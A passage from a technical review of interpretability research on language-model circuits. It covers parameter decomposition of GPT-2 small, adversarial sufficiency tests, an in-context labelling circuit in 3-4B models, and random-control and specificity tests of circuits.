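The 2.1% is a share of the pieces that are alive, meaning that they do something. The share of all 38,912 pieces would be only 0.5%, but that percentage depends on how many pieces the researchers provided at the start. The number of pieces alive is more informative. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly different definition of alive, when the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

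We can also estimate the share by counting the numbers stored. A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 subcomponents used at a token therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or roughly 1% to 3% of the 28 million original weights. All 9,972 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million, so the full decomposition may be no smaller than the original model.

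Those 205 pieces don't fully reproduce the model. The researchers measured the loss with different sets of pieces, always leaving out Δ, and compared each result with the original model's progress during training.

| What remains | Loss | Share of training at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
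| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces marked as important, 2.1% of the total, only approximate the full model. Used alone, they match the model's performance after 12% of its training. Switching the other pieces partly back on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so they are useful together even though the method marks each one as unimportant.

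When each method replaced all the MLP blocks, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active pieces. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders then did poorly on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

The subcomponents also span multiple attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. A circuit made of whole heads would have to include all of those heads, along with everything else they do.

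### Predicting "her" with six pieces or 150

To find the circuit for one prediction, the researchers keep the subcomponents fixed and train new importance values. The training rewards only a high probability for one chosen word at one position, and it penalises every subcomponent that remains. A subcomponent that remains at several token positions is counted once for each position.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for circuits with and without stochastic and adversarial masks, then tested each circuit in three ways.

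| Masks used in the search | Pieces | Probability with only the circuit | With the rest at random strengths | With the rest at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit easily passes an ordinary sufficiency test and even outperforms the full model. People can also understand how it works. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost" through the last layer's attention heads. The other two detect the verb and promote pronouns. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

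But the adversarial search can bring the probability of "her" almost to 0 without changing any of the six. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the mechanisms that would predict other words. In the full model, other pieces suppress those mechanisms. An ordinary sufficiency test removes the competing mechanisms and the pieces that suppress them at the same time, so both seem unnecessary. This also explains how the circuit can do better than the full model.

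A search with stochastic masks alone did not fix the problem. It found 14 pieces, and their probability under adversarial masks was again below 0.0005.

The larger circuit has 150 pieces, 25 times as many as the small one. At an average of 205 pieces per token, reproducing all of the model's predictions at the three tokens up to "lost" would take about 615 pieces, so the larger circuit has roughly a quarter of that number.

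The 150 isn't an exact measure of the mechanism's size either. Under adversarial masks, the probability is still below the full model's 0.586, so the circuit is missing something. Its size also depends on how strongly the search penalises each piece and on how many steps the adversarial search runs, which was only four here. A more thorough adversarial search would probably require a larger circuit.

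For "The prince lost", the same method found 160 pieces for predicting "his". Of the 150 pieces in the "her" circuit, 95 also appear in this one at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost". The small version again has six pieces. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

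### Which layers close an angle bracket

The second example gives more direct evidence that ordinary sufficiency tests can miss important parts. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search found a circuit of 158 pieces, while the search without stochastic or adversarial masks found one of 14. The 14-piece circuit predicts the bracket when it runs alone, but fails completely under adversarial masks.

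The researchers then removed the pieces through which the second layer's attention heads write their output at "v".

| Where they removed the pieces | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| The full model | 0.015 |
| The 158-piece circuit, with everything else off | About 1.000 |
| The 158-piece circuit, with everything else at adversarial strengths | 0.021 |

Removing the second layer's attention from the full model almost eliminates the prediction, even though that attention looks irrelevant when everything outside the circuit is turned off. This test doesn't depend on the adversarial search, and the adversarial result is close to what happens in the full model.

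In the larger circuit, the second layer's attention carries information from the opening bracket to "v", partly because it attends to recent tokens in general. This information helps the third layer's attention locate an opening delimiter and copy more details about it. Without the third layer's attention, the model still predicts a closing bracket, but no longer an angle bracket. The probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279, while that of ">" falls to 0.02.

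Two MLP pieces then help select the angle bracket in particular. Removing one lowers the bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The last layer's attention matters much less, apart from one piece that mainly sets the normal size of later activations. Removing the other pieces this attention writes through lowers the probability only to 0.498.

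Bushnaq and colleagues think that small circuits found without adversarial masks are likely to be misleading in general, which would affect much of the work on finding circuits. Their examples make this plausible, but come from a few prompts in one small model. The weight-sparse circuits were also found without adversarial masks, but removing them destroys performance, and at least one correctly predicted the complete model's mistakes.

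### How strict the test should be

The decomposition holds up only under a limited adversarial search. Researchers measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original model's on a batch of 128 texts.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has therefore found masks that make the model confidently wrong, even though the search can change only Δ and pieces that the method rates as less than fully important.

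Requiring the model to withstand every possible mask would be too strict. Suppose the model isn't using 100 of its mechanisms, and 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit while the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Normally this noise cancels, but an adversarial search could remove the 50 negative mechanisms and keep the positive ones, which would raise the logit by 5. To withstand this, the explanation would have to include all 100 mechanisms, even though they do nothing useful. The proofs about small networks had a similar problem, because they also had to allow for the worst combination of many small errors.

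Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same masks for every text in a batch. Random noise differs between texts, so masks that exploit it on one text should do little harm on most others, while masks that exploit a real flaw in the decomposition should do harm on many. Sharing masks reduces the problem, but the researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest basing the answer on the changes people actually want to make to a model.

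In one such change, the researchers edited a single piece that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but small trained additions to the same matrix worked better and had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. The researchers had chosen this task because the model had pieces that seemed to serve only emoticons.

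A perfect score against adversarial masks wouldn't rule out a second mechanism. If mechanisms A and B are each enough to produce a prediction, the method may mark only A as important. A then stays on under every mask, so finding B would require a necessity test that removes A.

Based on the published dimensions, the network that estimates the importance values has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model. Its estimates are used only to select the pieces that matter, and ablations test those selections, but the count of 205 pieces per token depends on the estimates. The network also mostly treats pieces as either important or not, though their true effects range from large to very small. The researchers suggest replacing these values with a sliding scale, which would give a short list of pieces for a rough account of the output and a longer list for a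 more exact one.

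## Models of one to four billion parameters: many weak heads and shared parts

Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. In models with one to four billion parameters, two difficulties that were minor in GPT-2 small become central. First, a model can spread one task over so many heads that removing any single head has little effect. Second, the parts that researchers find for one task can be necessary for nearly every task.

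### Labelling sentences from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines three open models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt lists up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after every compliment and "bar" after every complaint. The model must then label a new sentence, and it can only learn what the labels mean from the prompt.

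The researchers describe the mechanism as a lookup:

1. At each label, about twenty middle-layer heads record the class of the sentence before it.
2. At the query position, where the model gives its answer, other heads record the class of the new sentence. In Qwen, two heads do much of this.
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose recorded class matches, and copy those labels.
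4. Heads in the last layers turn the copied information into logits. About two dozen others, called brakes, lower the logit of the most recent label.

The readers work like induction heads, except that they match a sentence's class instead of a token. Two patching experiments in Qwen separate what the readers match from what they copy. Both measure the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 1 nat, the model gives the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

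Two patching experiments show that the values the eight sharpest readers take from the label positions carry the labels, while the keys carry the classes of the example sentences. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats and patching the keys raised it by 0.56. When they instead changed the class of one example sentence and kept its label, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and patching the values raised it by 0.10.

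### A sum that always comes out right

The researchers also calculated how much each component adds to the margin directly. The final residual stream is a sum of everything the components wrote, so

margin = (t + a₁ + a₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …) / S

Here t, aᵢ and mᵢ are the contributions of the token vector, the heads and the MLP blocks along the direction that separates the two labels, and S is the size of the final stream. In Qwen, the average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention in the nine layers before that contributed 0.14, and the late MLP blocks contributed −0.11. The full sum differed from the model's own margin by an average of 0.045 nats.

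This agreement is not evidence for or against the proposed circuit, because the sum would also match in an untrained network or with any other division of the heads into circuit and remainder. The researchers call it an accounting identity and use it only to check their measurements.

The sum also attributes an effect to whichever component wrote to the output last. Suppose a reader identifies the right label but writes it in a form that only a later head can use, and that head adds 1.0 to the margin. The sum gives the later head 1.0 and the reader 0, although removing either one would eliminate the whole effect. The discrepancy is milder in Qwen, where replacing the new sentence with one of the other class moved the margin by 1.33 nats. The direct contributions of attention in the readers' layers account for 0.36 nats of this, but patching the same attention outputs moved the margin by 1.10.

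### Keeping 79 heads, or 189

To test faithfulness, the researchers kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of all the others at the query position only. The results below use resampling, which takes the replacement outputs from another prompt with the same two labels.

| | "foo" and "bar" | "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the intact model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Margin with 79 heads kept | 0.27 | 0.67 |
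| Margin with no heads kept | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Share kept, dividing by the intact margin | 49% | 59% |
| Share kept, subtracting the empty circuit first | 59% | 51% |

The paper gives the share as about 60% for both kinds of label, but neither formula produces that figure for both. Without any heads, the model slightly prefers the wrong label for "foo" and "bar" and the right one for "zorp" and "quil", so subtracting the empty circuit raises the first score and lowers the second. The 95% interval for the lost margin on "foo" and "bar" is also wide, from 0.09 to 0.50 nats, so the share in the fourth row could be anywhere from about 9% to 84%.

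The replacement values matter even more than the formula. When the researchers kept an earlier set of 67 heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the margin for "zorp" and "quil" fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test couldn't distinguish the circuit from either. These averages are much further from the heads' normal outputs on this task, and replacing about a thousand outputs with them puts the late layers in a state they never normally reach.

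Replacement values can also inflate a circuit's measured performance. The first resampling control took them from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The replaced heads therefore still carried the right classes, and the 79 heads seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats on "foo" and "bar". With properly matched prompts, they scored 0.28 nats below it.

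The larger set of 189 heads came from prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". On these prompts, the original set kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples. Adding 110 heads that mattered there raised this to about 94%. Many of the added heads barely matter when the labels are made up, apparently because a familiar word can reach the output through many more heads than an arbitrary one. The share of heads in the circuit therefore depends on the labels, even for the same task.

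With made-up labels, the 189 heads alone had margins of 1.44 and 2.40, more than twice those of the intact model. After subtracting the empty circuit's margin, faithfulness is about 2.3 for both pairs, which is further from 1 than the scores of the 79 heads. The larger circuit therefore matches the model's margin less closely, even though it performs better. The late-layer heads it leaves out mostly reduce the margin.

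In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the same 189 heads also passed a necessity test. Removing them lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00 nats, compared with 0.60 and 1.00 for removing every head. But heads are only part of the mechanism. In the base model, removing the MLP blocks outside the late layers lowered the margin on prompts with made-up labels by 1.1 nats, from about 1.6.

### Why no single head is necessary

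Removing any one reader from Qwen lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers did not lower it. In Llama, removing any one of 288 upper-layer heads changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Yet removing 24 of its brakes together raised the margin by 1.90, and removing 20 of its readers together lowered it by 0.56. Testing only single heads could therefore have suggested that none of them has much effect.

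Part of the reason is that each head has a limited direct effect on the output. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so reversing a head's contribution moves the margin by at most 0.4 nats. A shift of 1.33 nats therefore needs at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads produce half of it and 46 produce 80%. This limit doesn't apply to a head's effects through later components. Patching the two heads that record the new sentence's class produced 40% of the shift, although removing either one caused a loss of only 0.12 to 0.14 nats.

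A few amplified readers cannot replace the rest, so limited strength is not the whole explanation. The researchers removed 17 of 20 readers, which caused a loss of 0.89 nats with "zorp" and "quil". Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that loss only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The other readers must carry information that these three lack. The paper does not explain why training spreads the work across so many readers.

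These results also suggest why the 79-head circuit falls short. Removing all the heads outside the circuit in Qwen's first twenty layers reduced the margin by 0.16 nats for "foo" and "bar" and 0.29 for "zorp" and "quil", more than half of the missing margin in each case. But of the 640 heads in those layers, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 when tested individually. This part of the remainder matters to the task, but it consists of hundreds of effects too small to study one by one.

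Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is less strict than requiring each head to matter in the intact model, because a head can meet it by mattering only when other heads are missing. The researchers did not test for minimality, so some of these heads might still meet the criterion.

### What a random set of heads costs

A circuit may look necessary simply because removing anything damages a model. The removed parts may do general work, and later layers then receive inputs unlike those they saw in training. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with what they call a capacity-conserved control. This is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They define

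necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

Suppose a model is right on 90% of prompts when intact, 70% with the random set removed and 30% with the circuit removed. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, but any removal of that kind would lower it by 20. The circuit's necessity is therefore (70 − 30) / 90, or 44%.

The correction for damage caused by removing random components can be large. In the final training stage of OLMo-2-1B, which has 272 heads and MLP blocks in total, removing one large circuit lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing a random set of components lowered it to 38–63%. For a smaller circuit on the same task, removing a random set did as much damage as removing the circuit.

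Sometimes a circuit leaves too few parts outside it for a proper random control. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the circuits for addition contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so a random set with the same composition would have to include most of the same blocks. Li and Subramani don't explain what they did in such cases.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses a similar control for induction heads. The test sequences contain a random pair of tokens and later repeat the first of them, so the model should predict the second. Xu selects heads that attend to the correct position at least 50 times as much as to an average position. The control removes the same number of other heads from the same layers.

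| Model | Heads in circuit | Intact accuracy | Without the circuit | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token. Removing its four induction heads lowers accuracy by 4.8 points, but removing four random heads from the same layers lowers it by 3.5. Li and Subramani's formula would therefore give this circuit a necessity of only 27%. Accuracy was also very low to begin with. OLMo's 1% on 2,000 sequences is only 20 right answers, which fell to one without the circuit.

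One random set is not always enough either. For a larger Pythia circuit of 11 heads, Xu tried nine random sets of the same size. Accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. A researcher who drew only one set could have concluded that the neighbouring heads were essential or strongly harmful, depending on the set. Xu recommends at least five sets when the control has a large or unexpected effect.

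### Circuits that serve every task

Even a circuit that passes this comparison may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested five models with two to four billion parameters on addition, true-or-false logic, name prediction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the components with either EAP-IG or RelP, the linear approximation that Arora and colleagues used to find neurons, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit contained the components kept on at least half of the prompts.

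They then compared the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with the average it loses when one of the other five tasks' circuits is removed instead. They call the difference the specificity gap. They measured overlap as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, but counted components instead of edges. The table also gives the same measurements for circuits made of MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
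|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average overlap between two tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |

Removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks hurts performance on that task barely more than removing another task's. Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points. Two circuits with 100 components each and an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 components.

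In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the start of the text. Another attends to whatever matters in the prompt, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in name prediction. This overlap looks more like general-purpose processing than an algorithm shared by the six tasks.

A gap near 0 doesn't prove that two circuits do the same work, because the gap will also be near 0 if removing either circuit makes the model useless. That may have happened in the two Gemma models, where MLP blocks make up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. This explanation has some support, since the addition circuit was specific in most models when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components.

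They also removed the shared and unshared parts of each pair of circuits separately. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the unshared parts of its circuit hurt other tasks at least about as much as the task itself.

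The choice of search method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Part of the disagreement may arise because Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of repairing a corrupted prompt. When a model contains backups, repairing a prompt identifies different parts than damaging it does. They did not test whether the two methods' circuits for a task could replace each other.

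Earlier studies treated overlap between circuits as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm, as Merullo and colleagues did for name prediction and the coloured-objects task. Li and Subramani also cite Lan and colleagues, who found that related sequence-continuation tasks share a subcircuit. They cite Mondorf and colleagues too, who found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits that combine into more complex ones. Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two circuits just because every task needs it. They find such components in their own results, but most of those shared by all the tasks in their Llama example are MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues compared attention heads and examined what those heads did, so their conclusion about those two tasks may still hold.

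### Specific neurons that change from prompt to prompt

The neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but they describe individual prompts poorly. On a typical task, about 96% of the neurons that score highly on one prompt are not in the task's circuit.

A circuit can miss components that matter for name prediction. Removing the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. Similarly, when Li and Subramani removed the 256 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that were important on at least half of the prompts, the model still predicted the right name every time. But removing each prompt's highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts.

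Using features instead of neurons did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. In Gemma, the average feature circuit had 226 features, while the average neuron circuit had 2,242 neurons, but the specificity gap was almost the same, at 28.3% of intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Consistency was only slightly higher with features for most tasks. Li and Subramani left the autoencoders' error terms in place, so these tests don't show what the features could do without them.

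### Adding up circuit shares

Adding up the sizes of the six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B overstates how much of the model they cover, because the circuits overlap. Each contains between 55 and 62 of the model's 700 heads and MLP blocks, and their sizes add up to 350, or 50% of the model. But this sum counts each of the 17 components shared by all six circuits six times, so there can be at most 350 − 5 × 17 = 265 different components. The overlaps between pairs of circuits narrow this to between about 115 and 190, or 16% to 27% of the model.

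The shares of a behaviour that depend on different sets of heads can add up to more than 100%. In Pythia 1B, removing the three induction heads eliminates 94% of the accuracy on repeated sequences, and removing eight previous-token heads eliminates all of it. The two sets have no heads in common, but induction needs both, so their separate losses add up to 194%.

One could instead count all the heads with a recognisable function. Xu reports that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in three models of 124 to 410 million parameters. But Xu counted only among the 30 highest-ranked heads out of 144, or 80 out of 384, depending on the model, so the share could not have exceeded 21%. In the three models of one to four billion parameters, 5% to 27% of heads had attention to the induction position that was clearly above chance.

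Tasks that share an MLP block may still use different parts of its capacity, which fits the low overlap between their neuron circuits. However, those circuits leave out most of the neurons that matter on any one prompt, and the omitted neurons could overlap between tasks. Comparing the important neurons on individual prompts from different tasks would help settle this.
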